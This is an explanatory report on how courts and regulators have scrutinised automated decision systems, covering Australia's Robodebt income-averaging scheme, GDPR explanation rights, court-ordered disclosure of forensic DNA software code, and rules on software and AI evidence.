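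The foundation alleges that no person is involved in these decisions, so the argument will probably be about their effect on drivers and whether an exception in Article 22 allows them. For that argument, the foundation commissioned the economics consultancy Oxera to analyze trip records that drivers had obtained through data requests. Oxera's preliminary estimate is that 48% of the drivers in the Dutch data earned less per hour on balance, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the UK data, 66.7% of drivers earned less, losing an average of £5,337 a year.

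Oxera could measure these losses without seeing Uber's software. But a fall in earnings alone does not show that the software caused it, because competition from additional drivers could have the same effect. To tell which was responsible, the court would probably need to know how the software sets pay, and Uber still holds that information. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

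## Why did Robodebt last four years when its error was simple arithmetic?

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, although government lawyers had doubted its method before it began and tribunal members later rejected it repeatedly. Anyone could have found the error with a calculator and a few payslips. But officials left the lawyers' doubts out of the proposal that went to Cabinet, and the tribunal's decisions were not public. When the question reached a court, the government conceded it, and no judge has heard evidence on how often the method produced a wrong debt.

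### How averaging turned a correct payment into a debt

From July 2010, Australian officials had to apply the income test for benefits one fortnight at a time. People reported their earnings for each fortnight, and those who earned more received less. The tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt spread those figures evenly across the fortnights they covered.

Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100. (These rates are invented.) A woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 in each. Her pay for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. On that income her benefit would fall by half of $900, leaving $50. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of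 the 13 fortnights and claims back $5,850, although she owes nothing.

With the same rates, averaging can also produce a correct debt or miss a real one:

| Invented person | Debt the system claims | Real overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year without claiming, then claims with no earnings | $5,850 | $0 |
| Claims all year and earns $600 every fortnight, but reports only $100 | $6,500 | $6,500 |
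| Claims all year and earns $1,000 in two fortnights, but reports nothing | $0 | $900 |

The second person's debt is correct because their income really was steady. The third person is not given a debt because $2,000 averaged over a year is $77 a fortnight, below the $100 threshold.

Steady income is unusual among people who move on and off benefits. Justice Murphy, who approved the first class action settlement in the Federal Court of Australia in 2021, wrote that this should have been obvious to senior officials, since many recipients have casual, part-time or intermittent work. Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging worked particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A student who finishes a course in November and starts a full-time job in January has both periods in the same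 tax year.

The first letter told people that it was "not a debt letter" and gave them 28 days before the agency might use the tax office's figures. The woman in the example would have had to prove that she earned nothing in particular fortnights, but employers don't issue payslips for fortnights without pay. The scheme also went back to the 2010–11 tax year.

### The advice that Cabinet did not see

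The Department of Human Services paid welfare benefits and designed Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. When Human Services first raised the idea in late 2014, before the scheme began, Social Services asked its own lawyers about it. They advised in writing that the law required actual fortnightly earnings and that averaging might not be consistent with it. Policy staff added, also in writing, that a debt calculated by averaging might be wrong.

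In February 2015 Human Services sent ministers a memo mentioning that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the Social Services minister, agreed on 20 February that officials should develop the plan. By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it said the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March as one of 51 social services measures in that year's budget. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure.

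The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) helps explain how a legal objection disappeared in under three weeks. The commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they prepared the submission. The Royal Commission's report, which Justice Beach quoted at length in the Federal Court of Australia's 2026 judgment, indicates that Social Services believed Human Services had dropped averaging. The Royal Commission also concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why legislation was no longer considered necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

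### Tribunal decisions that changed one debt at a time

People who disputed a debt could ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reconsiders government decisions on their merits. By 30 May 2017 its members had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. According to Shorten's ministerial reply in parliament, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, tribunal member Terry Carney made the first of five such rulings on 8 March 2017. Shorten also cited a Royal Commission count of 424 tribunal cases.

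A person who won at the tribunal could get rid of their debt, but Human Services did not have to change anyone else's as a result. The tribunal did not publish these first-tier decisions. They would have become public if either department had appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but neither did. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The government also had a financial reason not to appeal, since accepting a loss meant giving up one debt, while an appeal would have put all of them at risk.

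Tribunal members accepted averaging in 114 other decisions, so an official could have argued in good faith that the law was unsettled. But that uncertainty was a reason to appeal the decisions that rejected averaging. Justice Murphy wrote that the government could have spared people much of the hardship by following those decisions or asking a court to settle the question.

Some of those responsible did not know what the tribunal had decided. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The tribunal was making about 13,000 decisions a year, so an important one was easy to miss unless someone was assigned to look for it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended assigning officials to do this and publishing first-tier decisions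 that reach significant conclusions of law.

### How the Ombudsman came to clear the scheme

By the end of 2016 journalists and recipients were publicly questioning the accuracy and legality of the debts. Human Services paused the system in January 2017 to fix operational problems, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the system was consistent with the law, and Human Services resumed it.

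The Royal Commission found that Social Services gave the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice but falsely explained that it concerned a different proposal. Officials held back the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the proposal was the same. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

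The government could cite the Ombudsman's report as an independent answer to its critics. The Royal Commission also found that Alan Tudge, then the human services minister, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

An investigator could have seen that something was wrong by comparing a hundred averaged debts with payslips, even without seeing the legal advice. The Ombudsman's conclusion on legality, however, depended heavily on what officials disclosed.

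### Why so few people sued

The government asserted at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, roughly $4,100 each. It recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them, about $2,000 each, taking some of it directly from tax refunds and bank accounts.

Few people can afford to sue a government over $2,000. The reasonable legal costs of the class action had reached $8.4 million by 2021. Justice Murphy doubted that any commercial funder would have paid for it. He thought the case could go ahead only because the law firm Gordon Legal agreed to charge no fee unless it won and to cover the applicants if they lost.

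Individual reviews also removed possible test cases. If a person found old payslips, Human Services could use them to recalculate the debt without averaging. A person who paid still had a legal claim, but it was small and they might not have known about it. People with good records or spare money therefore tended to leave the system one by one.

Robodebt ended quickly once lawyers were preparing cases in the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior law officer, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The same month Gordon Legal announced that it was investigating a class action, which it filed on 19 November. On 27 November, in the individual test case *Amato*, the government consented to declarations that the debt was not valid because the information behind it could not have satisfied a decision-maker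 that the person owed the money.

### Concession, refund and settlement

The class action might have led to a fuller examination than *Amato*, but the government gave up the disputed ground in stages.

In its February 2020 defense, the government stopped disputing that averaging gave it no legal basis for a debt, but it still argued that it could keep repayments from anyone who had really been overpaid. In May it announced that it would refund all repayments of averaged debts, and by the time of the settlement in November it had returned about $707.9 million. The claim had started at $1.763 billion, and what remained was mostly interest on the refunded money. The barrister whom the court had appointed to represent the group's interests valued that interest at between $39 million and $194 million.

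The applicants did plan to call an expert, the economist Jerome Fahrer, but he was to testify about interest rates. Fahrer proposed a floor of 1.8%, the return on five-year government bonds, and a ceiling of 9%, the return on the country's Future Fund. Justice Murphy thought a court would probably choose about 5.5%. On $721 million held for two years, that comes to $79 million in interest. He therefore considered the $112 million settlement very favorable.

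The remaining defense could have led to a trial of the method. To show that people owed the money, the government would have had to compare the averaged figures with what those people had actually earned. Justice Murphy noted that it had filed such evidence only for the applicants. The two sides settled on 16 November 2020, the first day of a planned two-week trial.

Some of the letters uncovered real debts. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class were ineligible for compensation because their final debts were based on payslips, bank statements or other records. That share is not a success rate, however, because the class excluded everyone who had cleared themselves before receiving a debt.

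The government could have measured the error rate at modest cost by drawing 1,000 averaged debts at random and recalculating them from payslips, which it had the legal power to demand. If 600 had been wrong, it could have estimated the error rate among all averaged debts at 60%, give or take about three percentage points. A court could have ordered the same exercise, but neither side needed the answer by the time the case was ready for trial.

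Settling was reasonable for the claimants. Justice Murphy expected a trial to lead to an appeal that would take at least another year, and he thought the negligence claim against the government was weak. But the settlement left a misleading public record. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government wrote that the Federal Court had "found" the scheme unlawful, although the court had made its declarations with the government's consent.

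### Blunder or deceit

The applicants' lawyers suspected that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2020, on their second attempt, the applicants won permission to seek extra damages on that ground. Justice Murphy thought the claim would probably fail, and recalled the saying that, given a choice between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, "one should usually choose a stuff up".

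His reasons were about proof. Neither side intended to call the ministers or officials, so the claim depended on government documents, and the excerpts the applicants' lawyers relied on did not show that anyone actually knew. Australian law also requires a judge to consider how serious an allegation is. His view was sound on that record, but the record was incomplete.

The Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Its head, Catherine Holmes, wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis hidden, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied in September 2024 to appeal against the 2021 settlement based on the new documents. The parties reached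 a second settlement instead, after mediation in July 2025.

This settlement covers a new claim, misfeasance in public office. At trial, the applicants would have had to prove that officials exceeded their powers knowingly or with reckless indifference, and that they knew of or ignored the risk of harm. Justice Beach, who approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, accepted that these elements "are not easily made out". But he called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration" and wrote that its creators had shown contemptuous disregard for people's rights. He thought the case was stronger for the period from 2017 onward, when the problems were well known but the government continued the scheme for more than two years.

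In paragraph 71 of the Federal Court of Australia's 2026 judgment, Justice Beach said he could use the Royal Commission's report when approving a settlement, even though it was hearsay and opinion. He set aside the rules on expert opinion because the court was not dealing with "a technical question" on which a commissioner had technical qualifications. That was correct, since he was considering what officials knew and whether the government was liable for their conduct, and the accuracy of averaging was no longer at issue.

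The two judges disagree less than their language suggests, because they had different documents and each was deciding only whether a settlement was fair. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which heard more than 40 witnesses, came closest to a trial of individual conduct. It found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not. It referred neither of the two to prosecutors, partly because a criminal court could not have used their key admissions.

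The evidence therefore supports an explanation between a blunder and a conspiracy. Two officials, one in 2015 and the other in 2017, deceived people who might have stopped the scheme. According to Holmes, many others showed remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal.

The second settlement is worth up to $548.5 million, including up to $475 million in compensation, with the rest for legal and administrative costs. People who repaid an averaged debt can take $1,750 without proving any loss, or submit evidence and ask for more. The total is almost five times the $112 million of the first settlement, which gives a rough idea of how much the missing documents added to the value of the claims. The comparison is not exact, because the second settlement also covers psychiatric injury, including to people close to recipients whose deaths Robodebt contributed to.

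### A failure of law, administration or technology?

Much of the evidence fits the view that Robodebt was a failure of law and administration in which the technology was incidental. The software did what its designers intended, and Human Services had used averaging in some form before 2015. A clerk with a calculator would have reached the same $5,850. People were responsible for all the deceptions that kept the scheme going.

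One difference automation made was scale. Over its lifetime, the scheme asserted unlawful debts against an average of more than 8,000 people a month. Paying staff to collect payslips in every case would have reduced the savings that made the scheme attractive.

When the first letter went out, the average was only a reason to ask a question, and Justice Murphy found little force in the argument that asking it was coercive. If the person didn't answer by the deadline, the system treated the average as their real income. A meaningful human review at that point would have meant looking for evidence of steady earnings, and many files contained none.

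A change in the law could have made Robodebt lawful without making it accurate. If parliament had passed the legislation that Social Services originally thought necessary, the woman in the example would still have received a bill for $5,850, but the debt would have been lawful. She would have lost the argument that brought Robodebt down, and would have needed to show that the method was inaccurate, using the kind of evidence that the government never collected. Robodebt was unlawful largely because the law happened to require the accurate calculation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme treated the two faults separately, finding that averaging neither gave accurate results nor complied with the Social Security Act.

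The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, under which departments would explain their automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. The commission also suggested a body to audit such systems for fairness and technical soundness. Publishing Robodebt's rule would have been enough to expose the error, because a reader could have worked through an example by hand. The government accepted these recommendations in full or in principle in 2023. In March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for the legislation in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

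## How much of a model must be disclosed, and to whom?

Most systems are harder to check than Robodebt was. Judges have differed widely on how much a system's owner must disclose. Some have asked a company for a short, plain-language explanation, while others have ordered the release of source code, the instructions programmers write for the computer.

How much disclosure a person needs depends on what they are trying to prove. Someone who suspects a mistake in their own record needs to see the record and learn how much it affected the decision. Someone who thinks the method itself is faulty needs a way to test it, and may need the code.

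| What the owner discloses | Who usually sees it | What they can check | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain explanation | The person affected | Whether the stated reasons are lawful and fit their case | Whether the explanation is true |
| The person's own data | The person affected | Whether the records are correct | How much each record counted |
| Inputs and weights | The person or their expert | Whether the result follows from the formula | Whether the weights are justified, or the software really uses them |
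| The system, in private | A judge or regulator | Whether the secret is genuine and the explanation matches the system | Mistakes that only the person affected would recognize |
| Source code, under a confidentiality order | The other side's expert | Whether the software does what its makers describe | Whether the method is sound |
| Source code or rules, by publication | Everyone | Errors that affect people who would never sue | Whether the published version is the one in use |

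Disclosing more of one kind of information does not make up for withholding another. An applicant with the complete source code for a credit score, for example, would still not know what the agency had recorded about her.

### What counts as an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the court records as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. In October 2019 she won a final order for an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. The City Council of Vienna, responsible for enforcing the order, decided that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing more.

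CK took the council to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to determine what information Dun & Bradstreet had to give her. The expert listed the personal data the company had used, its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also included the scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check its explanation.

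The Vienna judges then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that a person has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company does not satisfy this right by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it (paragraph 61). For a credit profile, a national court could accept a statement of how far the result would have changed with different personal data (paragraph 62).

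The judges added that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the assessment that lost CK her contract differed from the favorable score it had sent her. They did not adopt the expert's list. Their ruling sets out how companies can make a decision understandable, but it leaves the person affected with little means of checking that the explanation is true.

### A formula or a changed fact

An invented lender shows the difference. It accepts applicants who score at least 540 and uses this formula:

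score = 620 + 5 × years at current address − 45 × missed payments in the past two years − 0.8 × percentage of credit limit used

Suppose the lender refuses a woman credit and sends her only the formula. She cannot contest anything yet, because she does not know what the lender has recorded about her or what score she needed. The lender then tells her that she needed 540 and that its records show two years at her address, two missed payments and 50% of her credit limit in use. Her score is 620 + 10 − 90 − 40 = 500, and she still has to work out what would have made up the missing 40 points.

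She learns from a second letter that the lender would have accepted her with one missed payment instead of two. She has a bank statement proving she paid one of those bills on time, so she can contest the refusal that day. Her corrected score is 545.

The lender could have chosen other statements that are equally true:

| Change in her data | New score | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment instead of two | 545 | Check it against her bank statements |
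| No credit in use instead of 50% | 540 | Pay off her balance and apply again |
| Ten years at her address instead of two | 540 | Wait eight years |

A lender that wanted to avoid an argument would mention the applicant's address, which she would be unlikely to dispute. A court that accepts this kind of explanation should therefore ask for the effect of every input the applicant could dispute.

The changed fact helps her most in contesting the refusal, but the formula could also help her detect an error. If the lender's software had given her 500 and the formula gave 560, she or her expert would know something was wrong, as CK did when her good score led to a refusal. She would also need the weights to argue that 45 points is too harsh a penalty for one missed payment.

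### What a judge or regulator can see in private

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled this incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must now give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already made Uber and Ola justify what they withheld, but the EU ruling also gives judges the material they need to assess a secrecy claim.

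Private inspection would have helped in *Loomis*, where nobody in court knew how COMPAS worked, and in the SyRI case, where the Dutch State showed the judges nothing they could verify. A judge who has the formula can recalculate the score and compare it with the company's explanation.

That judge would still miss some errors. In the lender example, the judge would see two missed payments and a correct sum. Only the applicant knows that she paid one of the bills. The judge may also need technical help, as the Vienna judges did just to decide what the company should disclose. The EU's trade secrets directive offers a compromise for cases about stolen secrets. A judge may limit who sees the documents, but must give access to at least one person from each side and their lawyers.

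### Source code for the defense's expert

In April 2017 two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Investigators found traces of DNA on a revolver and a ski mask, but some samples were too small or too mixed for ordinary analysis. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the mixture is if the suspect contributed to it than if an unrelated person did. The results linked Corey Pickett to the gun and the mask.

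Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code before the judge decided whether to admit the result. Cybergenetics, which treated the code as a trade secret, offered to let an expert read it under supervision, with only handwritten notes allowed and an automatic $1 million liability for any breach. Mark Perlin, a co-founder, estimated that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take one person about eight and a half years. The estimate counted against the company's offer, because nobody could review that much code by eye. The defense expert, Nathaniel Adams, wanted to run the code as well as read it.

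In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed a trial judge's refusal of the defense request and ordered prosecutors to produce the code, test records, bug reports and change logs. A protective order forbids the recipients to use or reveal the material outside the case. To obtain such material, a defendant must show a particular need for it. The trial judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the software company's property, and anything unusual about the case.

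Eighteen courts had refused defendants an independent review of TrueAllele's code. In the California case *Chubbs*, prosecutors themselves had asked Cybergenetics for the code and the company refused, according to Open Casebook's *Trustworthiness & Transparency*. The New Jersey judges thought courts had copied one another without examining the science. Perlin was an author of six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies, and none of the seven tested whether the code carried out the method correctly.

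The judges also argued that testing cannot replace code review, because there is no true value to compare a likelihood ratio with. A laboratory can check a breathalyzer against a blood sample, but no measurement shows that the right ratio is one million. This argument is only partly convincing, because laboratories can mix DNA from known people and count how often the program points to someone who did not contribute. If the ratios are sound, a ratio of 1,000 or more should turn up for at most one in 1,000 non-contributors. This check works well for modest ratios, but testing a ratio in the trillions directly would take trillions of comparisons.

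The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026). TrueAllele had produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion linking Anderson to a gun. The judges refused to order release of the code, calling the request a "fishing expedition". They asked whether the method could be tested and found that the defense had ample means to test it. The defense had the algorithm, a computer running TrueAllele, the DNA profiles from the case and about 27,000 others, and a log of changes to the code. Cybergenetics had also run the same data through five other programs, which gave similar ratios.

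The two courts applied different rules. At the time, New Jersey required a method to be generally accepted among the relevant scientists, and the judges counted computer scientists among them. The federal judges needed only to find the method reliable enough, and said that a hearing on expert evidence is not a way to obtain documents. The courts also disagreed about the facts, because the New Jersey judges believed that some errors can be found only by examining the code.

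### What reviewers have found

The best evidence for that belief is the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered the release of its code, reviewers found a function that dropped a DNA location from the calculation if certain frequencies there added up to more than 0.97. The program gave users no notice of this, and the published descriptions did not mention it. The function tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The city stopped using the tool, although it had passed several validation studies. Those studies may have missed the problem because the code changed after they were done.

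New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered a code review of the Alcotest 7110 breathalyzer in *State v. Chun* (2008), and outside reviewers found two errors that affected how prosecutors had used the device's results. In 2015 a court in Washington State let two defense engineers review the code of a newer model, the Alcotest 9510, under a protective order, according to Criminal Legal News' *Clash between closed source forensic tools and confrontation clause*.

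The *Pickett* judges also relied on the example of STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, but here their evidence was weak. They initially wrote that analysts had discovered errors after the developer had to reveal its code, and later conceded that testing had detected the errors first. The developer's reply, STRmix (2021), counts 14 errors in released versions. People noticed three in use and found the other eleven by calculating intermediate results separately. Outsiders had inspected the code three times without finding an error that affected performance, although some were present. The developer has an interest in this account, but it agrees with the court's concession about how people found the errors.

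One STRmix error occurred 22 times in a review of more than 20,000 cases, or about once in 900. A laboratory that tests 100 similar samples has about a 10% chance of triggering such an error. The Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office cited a study by 31 laboratories in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025) that used 2,825 samples. With that many, the chance is about 95%, though someone would still have to notice that the result was wrong. Large tests therefore catch most errors of this kind, but reading the code is more useful for finding an undocumented function like New York's.

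Access to code also does little if nobody examines it thoroughly. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a Superior Court of New Jersey judge admitted STRmix evidence after the defense's computer scientists had called a comprehensive review essential but had not completed one. In *Anderson*, the defense cited an average of six errors per thousand lines of code. That would mean about 1,000 errors in TrueAllele, but the average does not show whether any of them changes a result. The defense offered only this average, even though it had help from experts who had seen TrueAllele's code in another case.

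Some faults lie in the data used to build a formula, and a reviewer who sees only the final weights cannot find them. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho after its Medicaid program cut the budgets for their care. The state at first refused to reveal its formula, calling it a trade secret. Once the plaintiffs obtained it, their experts found that officials had discarded a large share of the records they meant to build it on, because the records were incomplete or contained errors. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process.

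### Publishing the rules or the code

The Civio foundation, a Spanish transparency group, asked the government for the source code of BOSCO. The program decides whether applicants count as vulnerable consumers, who are entitled to a discount on electricity, according to *Comentario de la Sentencia del Tribunal Supremo 1119/2025*. Lower courts had refused the request, citing intellectual property and security. On 11 September 2025, after weighing the competing interests, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to provide the code. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the court described access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against public bodies.

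Civio had not applied for the discount and, unlike Pickett, did not need to show that the code mattered to its own case. This kind of order therefore helps people who do not know that the software has treated them wrongly. Code is also easier to judge when the program only has to apply a law. If the law grants a discount to people earning up to €12,000 but the code requires "less than 12,000", a programmer who compares the two will see that the software wrongly refuses people who earn exactly €12,000.

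In May 2017 the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled on AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a new barn or road would add to protected nature areas, and so whether it can have a permit. The court required the government to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind AERIUS in full, in good time and without waiting for a request, so that opponents of a permit could challenge them. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, points out that legal writers had overlooked this requirement for partly automated decisions.

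For an environmental group, a model's assumptions are more useful than its code. In 2019 the Dutch Council of State struck down the nitrogen program that relied on the AERIUS model, because the government had counted on future reductions in pollution that were not certain. Checking the code for programming errors would not have revealed this problem, and the permits would have failed even if every calculation had been correct. The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, reported that AERIUS works correctly and found no unexplained differences from its other air quality systems, but this was not an outside check because RIVM had taken over management of AERIUS.

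### Trade secrets, security and gaming

Companies argue that disclosure would let competitors copy their work. This concern is real for publication, since Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software, but it is much weaker for disclosure to one expert under a court order. The *Pickett* judges noted that courts often order the release of source code in commercial lawsuits, and that a model order from California for patent cases sets no automatic financial penalty. STRmix offers its code to defense teams under a confidentiality agreement. This has evidently not ruined its business, since 89 laboratory systems were using the software by November 2024, according to the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office.

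Confidentiality can harm other defendants. Adams reviewed STRmix's code under an order that prevented him from disclosing exactly what it contained. An expert who found a serious error under such an order might have to stay silent while other courts relied on the same program.

A court can also stop the government from using a system without making the vendor disclose its trade secrets. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged scores that rated them by their students' test results. The company SAS calculated the scores with secret software, and the district did not check them. The district also said that correcting one teacher's score would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' scores. The federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. He wrote that if a public body's use of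 a secret algorithm is unconstitutional, the right remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not verify the scores independently.

This is a good remedy when a government bought the system and can make the decision another way. It would not have helped CK, because a court could not easily forbid phone companies from assessing credit.

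Security is mainly an objection to publication. Published code might show attackers a weakness in a program connected to tax or benefit records. Officials can remove passwords and network details and fix any flaws they find before they release the code, and a short delay for this is reasonable. A permanent refusal would leave the same weakness in place for anyone who discovers it another way.

The Dutch State objected that disclosing details of SyRI would help people game it, but this objection has little force against the other systems discussed here. People can't change their DNA to influence TrueAllele's results. The law already sets out the conditions for the Spanish discount, so reading the code would teach people little that would help them cheat. A borrower who learns that missed payments lowered their score by 45 points may start paying on time, which is what the lender wants. Where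 the objection is stronger, as with SyRI's cut-off, judges could let an expert examine the sensitive details under a confidentiality order.

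## What do expert witnesses contribute, and what can judges do without them?

Judges can make little use of code and data unless somebody interprets them, usually an expert witness. Experts played a small part in the four main cases. David Thompson, the psychologist who testified for Loomis, was the only expert whose evidence about the system figured in a ruling, and he had not seen its formula. Experts mattered more in three other cases, from England, Canada and Wales, and most of all in the English one, where they could read the software's internal error records.

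### How expert evidence reaches a court

In American and English trials, each side usually hires its own expert. The other side reads the expert's report before trial, and its lawyers cross-examine the expert in court. In England, an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the paying client, and judges can order the two experts to meet and list what they agree on.

A judge can also appoint an expert, who reports to the court and whose opinion both sides can challenge. Dutch and Austrian judges do this fairly often. A technical adviser helps the judge understand the material but gives no evidence, so the parties normally cannot cross-examine one.

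American judges also decide whether to admit an expert's opinion. Some states still use the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which an appeals court rejected an early lie detector because specialists did not generally accept the method. The US Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Under *Daubert*, a judge asks whether others can test the method and have done so, whether it has passed peer review, how often it is wrong, and whether specialists accept it.

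Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, expert testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, and apply reliable methods reliably to the case. Rulemakers amended the rule in 2023 because many courts were leaving juries to decide whether testimony met these requirements (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The side offering the expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets them.

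None of this applied to Loomis, because the rules of evidence do not bind a sentencing judge.

### Software output without an expert

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on software, but it does not clearly cover a witness who only ran it. A police officer, for example, might run a face recognition search and tell the jury about the match without knowing how the program works. Courts can therefore test the same output strictly or hardly at all, depending on who presents it.

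A committee of federal judges and lawyers drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few said there was no problem yet to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that prosecutors and others were already offering AI evidence without experts. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage this practice. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

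The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026. The new version covers only artificial intelligence and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft defines artificial intelligence to include any machine-based system that makes predictions for objectives people have set, so it would probably cover a weighted sum like COMPAS.

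Under the explanatory note, a judge should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain, but the side offering it could still get it admitted by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by producing validation studies with a low error rate. This is a sensible compromise, because validation can show that a method works even when its inner steps are obscure, while an explanation without validation shows only that the method sounds plausible. The note also tells judges to ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to the system.

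The committee chose to consult technology experts before publishing the new draft for comment, and its 15 October 2026 meeting in Boston opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026). By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the committee revives the rule, it is years away. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

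Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to statements by AI, with exceptions for reliable ones. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) recommends this proposal. Furman's committee had thought hearsay a poor fit, because the usual cure for it is to cross-examine the original speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Ontario is moving faster than the federal rulemakers. Its Civil Rules Committee expected to release the text of rules on AI-generated evidence in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

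### The English presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until 1999, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that the machine was operating properly. Parliament dropped that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended the presumption, as Computer Weekly recounts.

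The presumption saves time when nobody has reason to doubt a phone bill. But a defendant needs evidence of a fault to rebut it, and the owner of the computer usually holds the fault records.

The presumption also treats a computer's general accuracy as if it settled the disputed case. Suppose 12,000 shops use accounting software that wrongly reports a shortfall in one of every 1,000 monthly accounts. That is 12 false reports a month. If theft and carelessness cause 36 real shortfalls a month, a quarter of all reported shortfalls are false, although the software is right 99.9% of the time.

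The government reopened the question because of the Post Office scandal, in which prosecutors had used figures from the Horizon accounting system to convict hundreds of people who ran local branches. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. Justice minister Sarah Sackman warned against accepting digital evidence with "no questions asked".

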